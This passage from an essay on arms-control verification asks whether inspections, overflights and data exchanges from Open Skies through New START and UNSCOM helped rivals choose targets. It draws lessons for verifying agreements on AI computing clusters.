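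Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They argue that military and civilian systems will look the same from outside, and that states will not reveal algorithms that are also used in many other systems. They suggest that governments regulate how states use AI instead of what they possess, although a violation would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

This forecast goes beyond what they tested. Their data set leaves out enabling technologies such as electricity and microprocessors, which mainly support or improve weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They left them out because states had little to gain from limiting them, so the absence of agreements would not have been evidence about monitoring.

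The forecast also concerns limits on military uses of AI, which would require access to the software. Declaring how many chips a building holds requires much less access. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states could control the development of superintelligence even if the trade-off were less than ideal.

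### Sabotage is different from a decisive war

Conflict ends the game in Coe and Vaynman's model. Real governments have many options between peace and war, including sanctions, support for a rival's enemies, cyberattacks and drone strikes (Kenkel and Schram 2023). A government can use these repeatedly while its diplomats keep talking, and it can deny using some of them.

In the model, B always knows when A has broken the deal, because an invasion or an arms build-up is obvious. But sabotage can look like an accident, so a saboteur might take the benefits of the deal and attack anyway. The operators at Natanz were used to centrifuges breaking, and the owner of a data center would also have to work out whether a failed cooling system had been sabotaged. The model's security requirement is therefore too lenient for sabotage, because a deal that protected B would need some way of catching A,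 and the model has none.

The risk of getting caught also works in B's favor. A government caught staging a small attack loses its inspectors' access and the better relationship that came with it, so it may decide that delaying B's program by a few months is not worth that loss.

Better information for sabotage may not even benefit the monitor, although the model assumes that openness never makes A worse off. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) studies a rising state whose rival can slow it down with low-level attacks. The rising state does not know how capable the rival is, so it does not know how fast it can grow without provoking an attack. Schram finds that improving the rival's capabilities can produce worse outcomes because of how the rising state responds.

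### Openness can help the monitored state

Coe and Vaynman also assume that what monitors learn never helps B. They argue in a footnote that if a fact would help B and B could reveal it, B would already have done so, with or without a treaty. States do sometimes reveal military secrets for advantage, and Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal* that they are more likely to do so when the adversary may be unable to respond with countermeasures.

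Some facts are hard to prove without inspectors. An AI program that keeps copies of its models at several sites would want its rivals to know that destroying one building would achieve little, but an announcement alone would not convince them. If inspectors confirmed that the copies existed, an attack would be worth less to A, and a would be zero or even negative. There would then be no upper limit on safe openness. However, a convincing demonstration might also show A where the copies are.

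The model leaves out the kind of reassurance in the data center example, where inspectors found fewer than half the chips their government had feared. In the model, both states already know each other's costs and prospects, and A is uncertain only whether B is secretly arming, so monitoring helps only by enforcing a promise. Without a deal, B always stays closed, because opening up could only improve A's position. This is a good argument against disclosing anything without a commitment in return if a government's rival already has an accurate picture of its program. But a government whose rival badly overestimates its program might gain from disclosure even without a deal.

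### Who decides to attack?

In the model, A decides by comparing two numbers that both sides know. Levy, in *Preventive War*, traces the decision to leaders' perception of a rising adversary and their fear of decline, neither of which B can observe directly.

A small misjudgment can break the deal in the example. With a at 2 and openness at 0.5, an attack is worth 7 to A, which is below the limit of 7.41. If a new government in A believes an attack would be worth 8, the deal can no longer satisfy both sides, although B has disclosed nothing new. Even officials within one government may disagree about the risks of openness. Coe and Vaynman describe a 1984 dispute over chemical weapons inspections, in which the Pentagon's civilian leaders favored unimpeded access to government sites, but the Joint Chiefs, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected.

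In the model, B responds by closing again, which immediately removes the advantage A gained from openness. Real inspectors remember what they saw, so closing protects only facts that soon go out of date, not lasting ones such as the location of a large data center.

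## Did Cold War overflights, inspections and data exchanges help either side aim its weapons?

Missile silos and bomber bases, like large data centers, stay in one place, so an attacker who learns their locations can use that information for years. American and Soviet officials argued about this throughout the Cold War. They worried about counterforce targeting, which means aiming at an opponent's weapons and command posts instead of its cities. A state that could find all of its rival's nuclear weapons might destroy them before the rival fired any.

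Whether a disclosure helps an attacker aim depends on its marginal value, which is what it adds to what the attacker already knows or could easily find out. An address the attacker already has adds almost nothing, even if its owner thinks it is secret.

### What the CIA expected inspectors to learn

In May 1951 American intelligence officers considered a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to count and verify each other's forces, including atomic weapons. The CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* assumed that Moscow would join in bad faith. But the agency thought the United States might still gain more at first. The Soviets already knew far more about America than Americans knew about the Soviet Union, so early inspections would probably teach the Americans more. That advantage would shrink as inspectors moved on to more sensitive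 matters.

The CIA wanted inspectors to check numbers, types and sizes but avoid technical specifications and performance. It wanted to exclude research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons altogether. Its published conclusions do not mention bombing targets. The agency was trying to protect a technological lead, and it may have assumed that Soviet planners could find American factories without an inspector's help.

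Soviet leaders had the opposite problem, because the locations of their bases really were secret. Coe and Vaynman quote a top secret American paper from 1963, which concluded that Moscow objected to inspection mainly on military grounds, because access to Soviet territory "might yield additional target information" and so improve an American counterforce strike. American officials worried more about missing Soviet cheating. They could focus on that because they expected Moscow to refuse inspections, and they sometimes proposed inspections that they would not have accepted at home.

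### Open Skies in 1955

At a summit in Geneva on July 21, 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph them. *Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990) traces the idea to a panel of experts who wanted to test how serious the Soviets were about disarmament.

The detailed plan that American diplomats presented that August would have given each side a remarkably full set of targeting information. Each government would disclose the strength, command structure and position of all its major units, and list every military plant and installation with its location. Each could then fly unlimited photographic missions over the other's territory, with a representative of the host country on board, and post observers on the ground to check the information it had received.

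Khrushchev told Eisenhower at the summit that the idea was a "bald espionage plot". The Soviet objections were milder in public at first. Premier Bulganin said in August that photography would achieve little because both countries were large enough to hide anything. By the winter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956), Soviet officials had stopped calling the plan ineffective and started calling it a menace that would identify targets for the American air force.

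These complaints are hard to reconcile, since photographs that missed everything important would be no use for targeting either. Even so, the charge about targets was reasonable. The magazine championed American airpower and had no wish to flatter Moscow, yet it conceded that the bargain was unequal. Anyone could photograph 99 percent of the United States by hiring a private plane, and the magazine was sure the Soviets had done so. American photographs of the Soviet interior were patchy, because Soviet defenses shot down aircraft that flew far inland and camera balloons drifted with the wind. The Americans would therefore have learned a great deal from identical flights, while the Soviets would have learned very little.

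The magazine also suggested a motive unconnected with bombing, which was that the photographs would have shown the Soviet labor camps.

Both governments later suggested opening limited areas, but neither offered the places its rival most wanted to see. The Americans wanted a test zone of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles that contained a few ordinary units but no sensitive installations. In 1957 the Soviets offered eastern Siberia and Kamchatka, parts of which the Americans believed to be largely undeveloped.

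### What the U-2 and the first satellites added to American target lists

Eisenhower approved the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, eight months before he went to Geneva. It first flew over the Soviet Union on July 4, 1956. Two months earlier, six American reconnaissance bombers had flown side by side over the North Pole into Soviet airspace in daylight, and a Soviet radar operator could not have known whether they carried cameras or bombs.

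American planners badly needed new photographs because they had been choosing targets with the help of pictures captured from the German air force in 1945 and returning prisoners' memories of the Soviet factories where they had worked. U-2s made about two dozen flights over Soviet territory, photographing roughly 15 percent of the country, before the Soviets shot one down on May 1, 1960. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told senators soon afterwards that the flights had yielded information on airfields, missile tests, nuclear weapons storage, submarine construction and atomic plants. A counterforce planner would want all of these on a target list.

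The same flights also revealed far fewer long-range Soviet bombers than the US Air Force had feared, which helped Eisenhower resist pressure to build more American ones.

In August 1960 the first successful CORONA spy satellite returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. That year American officers compiled the first single national target list. They considered more than 80,000 sites in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and selected 3,729 to attack. Because so little of the Soviet Union had been photographed before that summer, much of the list must have come from older sources.

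Overhead photography mattered most for missiles, which were new and few. In September 1961, largely because of satellite pictures, American analysts cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. During the Berlin crisis that same month, White House aide Carl Kaysen sketched a small surprise attack meant to destroy the Soviet nuclear force on the ground. It had 88 aiming points, most of them at bomber bases and the rest at missile sites. President Kennedy never ordered such an attack, but the plan, which did not rely on any Soviet declaration, shows how far reconnaissance had already made a disarming strike thinkable. By the middle of 1964, American satellites had photographed all 25 existing Soviet intercontinental missile complexes.

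Khrushchev seems to have partly understood this. In July 1962 he discussed a new American plan with Llewellyn Thompson, the departing ambassador, whose telegrams appear in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The plan would divide each country into zones, and the share of zones open to inspectors would match the share of weapons given up. Khrushchev objected that he had only a limited number of rocket bases, that the Americans knew where they were, and that they could arrange to inspect them all. In the same conversation he said that rocket bases could be camouflaged.

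Thompson concluded that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but probably cared more about concealing his relative weakness. The two worries are hard to separate, because a planner who learns that a rival has only a few dozen missiles also learns that destroying all of them might be feasible.

### Three test-ban inspections or seven?

By then the two powers and Britain had spent four years trying to agree on a nuclear test ban. The United States held that remote instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so it wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

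*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the haggling over how many inspections to allow each year. In the early 1960s the American figure was 20, enough to sample a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. Washington later treated 8 to 10 as sufficient to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider 6 or even 5. The Soviets usually offered 3. They withdrew that offer in late 1961 and returned to 2 or 3 at the end of 1962.

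Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections a year because he understood that the Americans would settle for that number. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* of April 1963 told the ambassador to deny, if asked, that the United States had ever meant to give that impression. By then the West was asking for at least seven a year. A newspaper report from that month, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

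On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would not accept even one inspection. Harriman recorded his explanation in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Khrushchev compared the promise that inspectors would not spy to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman replied that someone could stay in the room and watch the cat, Khrushchev said it would eat the bacon as soon as the watcher looked away.

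At the same meeting Khrushchev offered to admit Western inspectors for another purpose. They could stand at railway junctions, airfields, ports and major roads in agreed zones and watch for forces massing for a surprise attack. Harriman asked whether missile bases would be included. Khrushchev said no, because missiles and their launching pads were stationary and could not be massed. He was mostly offering information about movements, which goes out of date within days, while keeping the fixed missile sites closed to inspectors.

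Seven visits would probably not have endangered Soviet missiles much more than three. Each would have taken a small team to the place where seismographs had located a tremor. The Americans might have been tempted to call a tremor suspicious because it happened near a site that interested them, but their satellites were already photographing such sites repeatedly. The number of visits mattered more for catching cheating, which seven visits would have been more likely to detect than three.

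Unlike satellites, however, inspectors could have talked to people and seen the condition of equipment. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The three governments avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty they signed that August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and required no inspectors.

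### From satellite counts to lists of coordinates

In 1962 an interagency panel in Washington, the Inspection Study Group, examined how well American intelligence could check a Soviet declaration of arms without Soviet help. American intelligence could probably do so for strategic aircraft, fixed missile launch sites, large surface ships and missile submarines, but it was weak on the number of missiles the Soviets held and on mobile launchers on land.

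The panel nevertheless wanted future declarations to give the name and coordinates of every location. It explained that the Soviets had evaded earlier declarations by using special designations that nobody could match to real equipment. With coordinates, the other side can check each entry against satellite photographs and catch false ones.

The panel's findings also suggest that declarations would be most useful for targeting if they covered missiles in storage or on trucks, though a government would be less able to check them. When a government can check an entry with its own cameras, it can also find the site without being told.

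Negotiators first tried to avoid declarations. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers, with inspections to verify the freeze. As Coe and Vaynman recount, the Soviets refused, and American officials privately decided that they did not want such inspections in their own plants either. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972 by limiting silos and submarine launchers, which satellites could count, instead of missiles. Each side relied on its own satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaty called "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other side's sensors or deliberately hide forces from them.

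The Soviets were so secretive during these talks that one of their generals asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of Soviet diplomats. Later agreements required much more disclosure.

| Agreement | What each side handed over | Site coordinates | Kept from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Almost nothing; the text did not even state how many land-based launchers each side had | No | Little to withhold |
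| SALT II (1979, never ratified) | Totals for each type of launcher and bomber | No | Nothing; both sides' totals were in the published text |
| INF (1987) | Missiles and launchers at each declared site, with diagrams and photographs | Yes | Little; the coordinates appeared in print |
| START (1991) | Forces at each base, technical data on missiles, and measurements from flight tests | Yes, under a separate agreement | Coordinates and site diagrams |
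| New START (2010) | Forces at each base every six months, a unique identifier for each missile and bomber, and notices of changes | Yes | Coordinates, identifiers and site diagrams |

The early steps were modest. In SALT II, the Soviets declared 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 950 launchers on submarines and 156 heavy bombers. The Americans declared 1,054, 656 and 573. These totals gave no locations, so they couldn't help either side aim, and American analysts had already been counting Soviet silos for years. But it was new for Moscow to state its own numbers, and a Soviet negotiator reportedly remarked that this had undone four hundred years of Russian history.

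Under START, each government gave the coordinates of its sites to the country best able to destroy them, and both agreed to keep the coordinates from everyone else. That makes sense if both assumed that their rival already knew the locations, and were worried about third countries, terrorists and protesters who might not know them.

A declared position is a poor basis for aiming a weapon, even at a silo. The INF lists gave coordinates to the nearest second, which is about 30 meters of latitude. That is precise enough for most purposes, but a planner could not rely on coordinates supplied by the country being targeted. The planner would measure the position again from satellite pictures, so the declaration would save little more than some searching.

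### A sensor at one factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The most important Soviet one, the SS-20, traveled on a truck that could move at night and evade satellites. The United States therefore proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with almost unlimited access to any site connected with missiles.

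The Soviets refused. When they later became more willing, American officials had to consider Soviet inspectors making the same demands in the United States. One outside expert warned of "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities". Officials began to call the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA recommended having no on-site inspections at all, even though they would have given its own analysts more information.

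The hardest case was a Soviet plant that had built the SS-20 and would keep building the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles looked alike from outside, and their first stages were identical. Opening every canister would have shown which missile was inside, but it would also have exposed the SS-25's design.

The two missiles' second stages had different dimensions, so American engineers proposed an X-ray sensor at the plant's exit. As a canister left, the sensor measured the second stage through the casing. That was enough to show that the missile was not an SS-20, so inspectors did not need to see the rest. The Soviets received similar rights at one American plant. This is an example of managed access, or inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. Suspicion continued, and the Soviets later complained that the sensor's images were several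 centimeters larger than the agreement allowed.

Soviet politicians had meanwhile become less afraid of inspectors. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspections in Europe would expose how disorganized Soviet divisions were and let foreigners "see all that shame". His political colleagues outvoted him. They had come to think that the generals were protecting their own reputations more than the country. By 1987 the Soviets were proposing to let inspectors inside missile plants, although the Americans were asking only to post inspectors at the gates.

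In this argument, both sides were guarding designs, manufacturing methods and embarrassing facts about their armed forces, and almost never locations. The treaty's lists gave the position of every declared missile base, but each government had to destroy the banned missiles within three years, so the missiles were useful as targets only briefly. Some Soviet bases remained useful to American planners, though, because the SS-25 moved into them.

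The lists revealed more about what satellites could not see. Satellites could count launchers and their garages, but American agencies had only been able to guess how many spare missiles were kept indoors, and they had disagreed. Moscow declared 650 SS-20 missiles, 245 of which were not deployed.

### Silos, garages and missiles on the road

A complete list can be of some use even to an attacker who already knows most of it. Suppose a country has 100 missile sites, its rival has found 95, and an attack destroys 95 percent of the sites it targets. On average 9.75 sites survive: the 5 that the rival missed and 4.75 that it failed to destroy. If a truthful declaration reveals the missing 5, the average falls by about half, to 5, although five surviving nuclear missiles would probably still deter the attack. If the rival had already found all 100 sites, the list would make no difference.

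By the time the superpowers exchanged site lists, satellites had been photographing Soviet silos for more than two decades. Silos were hard to hide because they took a long time to build and required heavy construction in the open. American silos were no better hidden, since the Air Force had built them on open farmland beside public roads. The exchanges must therefore have added almost nothing to either side's ability to target fixed silos.

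Mobile missiles are a harder case. START required each side to keep its road-mobile launchers, when they were not on maneuvers, inside declared areas of no more than five square kilometers. A base's launchers could disperse over as much as 125,000 square kilometers, an area slightly smaller than Greece. Dispersing could therefore make the area an attacker had to search for a launcher up to 25,000 times larger, and a list updated every six months could not help the attacker follow it.

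The declarations did list how many launchers belonged in each group of garages, which would help an attacker who struck without warning while the launchers were parked there. Satellites already showed the garages, but not always what was inside. For a few years, the INF Treaty also let the Americans ask, up to six times a year, for an SS-25 base to open its garage roofs and display the launchers. The Soviets had six hours to comply and then had to leave the launchers on display until twelve hours after the request. In principle, an attacker could have used such a request to keep the missiles in place.

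The negotiators saw this danger. START let either side scatter its mobile missiles in a crisis for as long as it wanted, and suspended inspections of them during that time. The disclosures were therefore most informative in calm periods, when an attack was least likely. Missile submarines had similar protection. The treaties counted them and listed their bases, but neither navy had to report where they were patrolling.

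A declared data center, like a missile silo, stays in one place, but engineers can move a copy of a model's weights in hours, much as a crew can move a mobile launcher.

Treaty information may still have reached target planners. Intelligence agencies use whatever they have, and war plans from the 1990s onward remain largely secret. But there is no known declassified case in which either side found a strategic target because the other had declared it.

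### The Open Skies Treaty and the American withdrawal

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989, after 34 years, as a way to build confidence between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, according to *Open Skies*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. The resulting treaty dates from 1992, came into force in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. It allowed unarmed flights over a member's whole territory, including military bases, at 72 hours' notice. The host inspected the aircraft and put its own people on board. Cameras could distinguish objects about 30 centimeters across, and any member could obtain copies of the pictures.

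American military leaders came to dislike the Open Skies Treaty. General Vincent Stewart, who ran the Pentagon's intelligence agency, told Congress in 2016 that digital cameras and later processing of the images gave Russia valuable basic intelligence on American bases, ports and infrastructure. In May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He complained that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and said it appeared to be using the pictures to support "an aggressive new Russian doctrine of targeting critical infrastructure" with precision-guided conventional weapons.

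The charge resembles the Soviet one of 1955 with the roles reversed. The treaty's defenders, who included former secretaries of state and defense, replied that commercial satellites sold pictures almost as sharp. Advance notice of flights gave the host country time to cover sensitive equipment. The United States could obtain copies of everything that Russia photographed, and American crews had flown over Russia at least twice as often as Russian crews had over the United States. European governments added that they had no comparable satellites and would lose a source of reassurance.

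The defenders were right about locations, since power stations and ports do not move and appear on public maps. But Pompeo's charge had some basis. Russia had only a handful of high-quality photographic satellites, so it gained more from the flights than the Americans did, much as the Americans would have gained more in 1955. An aircraft can also fly beneath clouds and take pictures from chosen angles, which might help a planner decide which part of a plant to hit. The flights also gave Russia a source of images that did not depend on commercial sellers, who can refuse a customer.

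That makes some marginal value plausible but does not show that it was large. The administration gave no public example of a target that Russia could not have mapped by other means. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021.

### After New START

The New START treaty was the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The two sides carried out 328 inspections under it and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped supplying data, and the United States withheld its own data in response.

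The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with nothing to replace it. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year, but the offer did not include inspections or data exchanges. The treaty's ban on hiding long-range forces from the other side's satellites also ended. A 1988 agreement still requires each country to warn the other before it test-launches a long-range missile.

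American officials had complained since the suspension that they could no longer confirm how many warheads Russia had deployed. Inspectors used to choose a missile at a base and count the covered warheads on it, which satellites cannot do because they cannot see inside a missile's nose. The silos are still where Russia last declared them, and American satellites still pass over them.

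## Were weapons inspections in Iraq used to choose targets?

Unlike the countries where American and Soviet inspectors worked, Iraq in the 1990s could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States, which gave the UN's inspectors much of their intelligence, was also trying to bring down the Iraqi government. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed some of the places the inspectors had spent years studying.

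### How UNSCOM worked

The terms that ended the Gulf War in April 1991 barred Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. Economic sanctions were to last until Iraq had disarmed. The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the disarmament, and left the nuclear inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

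Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, described its two jobs in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000). One was monitoring, in which inspectors repeatedly visited factories they knew and checked the machines, raw materials and staff against their lists. Iraq seldom objected to this. The other was searching for things Iraq had not declared, which led to the confrontations.

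*The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reports that more than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years. Many were on loan from their governments. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, and the United States became its main supplier of spying equipment.

At first Iraq did have something to hide. In 1991 Saddam Hussein had most of the banned weapons secretly destroyed, along with the records that could have proved it. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based on captured Iraqi documents, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil told the scientist drafting the nuclear declaration to write only about activities "that are known already". After Kamil defected to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq led the inspectors to boxes of documents on his chicken farm and admitted that it had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads.

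UNSCOM now began to investigate how Iraq had hidden all this for so long. According to The Nation's *Whistleblower's Trill on Iraq*, the American inspector Scott Ritter, who championed this approach, put it at the center of every major confrontation from then until the bombing. The investigation led to the Special Security Organization, which concealed weapons documents and also guarded Saddam. Inspectors looking for the documents needed to know where its offices were, how its units moved and what they said over the radio, and anyone planning to kill Saddam would have wanted the same information.

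### What American intelligence took from the inspections

The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story in January 1999, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* (1999). It admitted that, at UNSCOM's request, the United States had supplied reconnaissance photographs and installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. American officials passed on the parts about banned weapons to Richard Butler, Ekeus's successor, and to Butler's American deputy. They kept the rest, and blamed Iraq for this because it had given the same people the job of guarding both the weapons and the regime. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that the listening went on intermittently for nearly three years.

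According to Weiner, only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to the eavesdropping system from March 1998. Russia, China and France, which also sat on the Security Council, did not. Ekeus first complained in public in 2002, when he told Swedish radio that the United States had sought information about how Iraq's security services were organized and about Saddam's whereabouts, BBC News reported. His statement is the most important testimony from inside UNSCOM's leadership, because he had defended the organization for years and had no obvious reason to help Baghdad.

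Other claims rest on unnamed sources. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. If the report is right, the operation had nothing to do with banned weapons and UNSCOM did not know about it. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* records that Butler, Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing of such an operation. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but insisted that all of it was meant to support UNSCOM. He would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known.

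A more alarming allegation is that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with Iraqis plotting a coup. Coe and Vaynman treat the CIA's penetration of the inspection teams as established but say only that the agency "reportedly" used the visits this way.

Butler said that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody. The State Department's spokesman denied only that Americans and UNSCOM staff had gathered intelligence together "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". According to the news report archived by Global Policy Forum, that did not rule out that an operation meant to find weapons had also penetrated Saddam's security. The spokesman's denial also did not address what Washington later did with the results.

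### The targets of Operation Desert Fox

On December 15, 1998, Butler reported that Iraq was still not cooperating, and then withdrew the inspectors. The bombing, called Operation Desert Fox, began the next night and lasted 70 hours. President Clinton said its mission was to attack Iraq's weapons programs and its capacity to threaten its neighbors.

The defense analyst William Arkin obtained the target list and published his findings a month later in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999), the source of the breakdown below.

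| Official category | Targets | Hit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defenses | 34 | 24 | Sites that could threaten the attacking aircraft |
| Command and control | 20 | 18 | Palaces, Ba'ath party headquarters, state television |
| "WMD security" | 18 | 18 | Offices and barracks of Saddam's guards |
| Weapons industry | 12 | 12 | Missile plants, a biological research center |
| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 | Corps and division headquarters |
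| Airfields | 6 | 5 | Helicopter bases, fields thought to hold drones |
| Economic | 1 | 1 | Part of an oil refinery |

Arkin counted 49 of the 100 targets as parts of the regime itself. He evidently reached that number by adding most of the Republican Guard headquarters and the helicopter bases to the 38 targets labeled command and control or "WMD security". He counted only 13 related to making chemical or biological weapons or missiles.

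The Pentagon's label for Saddam's guards had some basis. UNSCOM also believed that those units were hiding weapons, so bombing them could pass for disarmament. But that reasoning didn't fit targets such as a party headquarters or a television transmitter, which were unlikely places to hide missiles, and officials kept hinting at a larger aim. Defense Secretary William Cohen said on December 18 that the United States was not trying to destabilize the regime, yet Clinton, in announcing the strikes, had called a new Iraqi government the best answer to the threat, as the Arms Control Association noted. Conversino (2005), in *Operation DESERT FOX*, quotes the British defense secretary, George Robertson, saying more bluntly that if the Republican Guard stopped supporting Saddam, "his brutal regime is under immediate threat".

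Arkin says outright that the inspections supplied targets. He writes that the folders UNSCOM compiled to inspect particular buildings "became the basis for the targeting folders" that pilots and missile crews used. He had the target list and had communicated with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew the planning, but he named none of them. The Washington Post and The Boston Globe had already reported something similar, citing people in Annan's office. Conversino also writes that the planners benefited from UNSCOM's information, but he cites Arkin for it, so his account isn't independent evidence.

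The 1998 target list fits the claim. American aircraft hit two installations connected with Saddam's protection in 1991, and such places made up a fifth of all the targets in 1998. Some were offices the Americans had not known about during the Gulf War. However, in the seven years between, the United States also watched Iraq with satellites, flew over much of it and talked to defectors. It certainly knew the location of any palace its aircraft had already bombed in 1991. Nobody outside the government can say how many of the guard barracks would have been missing from the list without UNSCOM.

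The evidence is better for the missile plants. UNSCOM had cameras at all the suspected plants, and its inspectors had catalogued the machines that Iraq would find hardest to replace under sanctions. A satellite could have found the buildings but could hardly have identified those machines. This is the clearest known case of an attacker learning from inspection records which part of a site mattered.

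General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, allowed only targets that his staff had identified with a high degree of certainty. His planners left out suspected chemical and biological production sites because they could not identify them with enough certainty. The rule therefore left the plants that Iraq had opened to cameras open to attack, while any secret workshop would have been safe. An Iraqi official could reasonably have concluded that cooperating with the monitors had been a mistake.

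The bombing also deprived the attackers of information about Iraq, because the inspectors stayed away for four years. Zinni eventually estimated that the bombing had set back the missile program by two years. But the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated the weapons programs after the 2003 invasion, found that missile work sped up after the inspectors left. Former Iraqi officials told the group that they had been satisfied with the outcome because they preferred sanctions without inspections to sanctions with them.

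### Was Saddam protecting himself or bluffing Iran?

After the invaders found no weapons stockpiles in Iraq in 2003, people asked why its government had acted as if it had something to hide. Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist at George Mason University, looked for the answer in captured recordings of Saddam's meetings. Coe and Vaynman base their account of Iraq on his 2018 study.

Koblentz argues that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s to protect Saddam's life and rule. Saddam had already survived uprisings, coup plots and assassination attempts, some of which had American support. On the tapes, he and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime's internal security. Almost all the inspections Iraq blocked involved sensitive sites such as the palaces and the facilities of the Special Security Organization, which fits this explanation.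 The palaces were big enough to hold a weapons laboratory, so inspectors had good reason to visit them. But Saddam lived in them, and a visitor would have learned how his guards protected him.

The better-known explanation is that Saddam was bluffing because he wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988, to keep suspecting that he had chemical weapons. American investigators adopted a version of this explanation after the 2003 invasion, and *Beware of Dog*, an essay based partly on the FBI's interrogations of Saddam, defends it.

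Koblentz replies that the investigators mistook Saddam's motive. If Saddam had wanted to look armed, he could have turned inspectors away from any factory, but Iraq tolerated routine monitoring and resisted mainly where his own safety was at stake. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on the same archive, reports no new evidence for the bluff. In one recorded meeting, Saddam worried that his own colleagues might think he still had weapons and told them, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

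Saddam's later words do not settle the matter. According to the FBI's notes of a June 2004 conversation, he said he had refused to let the inspectors return because he worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American retaliation. He thought the inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to do the most damage. He was a prisoner talking to his captors and may have preferred to be remembered as Iraq's defender against Iran. But the remark is more about giving away targeting information than about pretending to have weapons. It also concerns the years after 1998, whereas Koblentz is mostly explaining the years before, so they could both be right.

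*Sanctions with Inspectors* adds a third motive. By 1996 Saddam's circle had decided that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright strengthened that belief in March 1997, when she rejected the argument that sanctions should end once Iraq gave up its banned weapons. That belief probably explains the final break in 1998 better than fear of spies, because the spying had been going on for years. Fear of spies better explains which sites Iraq kept closed to inspectors before then.

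This third motive also weakens a claim by Coe and Vaynman. They use Iraq as their example of a trade-off too severe for any deal. Without that trade-off, they argue, Saddam would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. But Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and Hans Blix, who led them, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence for them. The United States invaded anyway. By then President Bush wanted Saddam gone, and openness about weapons could not have satisfied him.

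### Why a true denial was hard to believe

From about 1996, Iraq was telling the truth when it said it had no banned weapons programs. It was also right that spies were using the inspections, but American officials took this complaint as an excuse to support its denial that it had weapons programs.

Iraq's refusal to open a site is weaker evidence of hidden weapons if Iraq had another reason to refuse. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and that if it does, it would refuse to open a security headquarters 90 percent of the time. If an Iraq without hidden weapons would refuse only 10 percent of the time, a refusal raises the chance of hidden weapons from 50 to 90 percent. But if the inspectors' findings are reaching a government that wants Saddam overthrown, an Iraq without hidden weapons might refuse 80 percent of the time. A refusal would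 then raise the chance only to about 53 percent.

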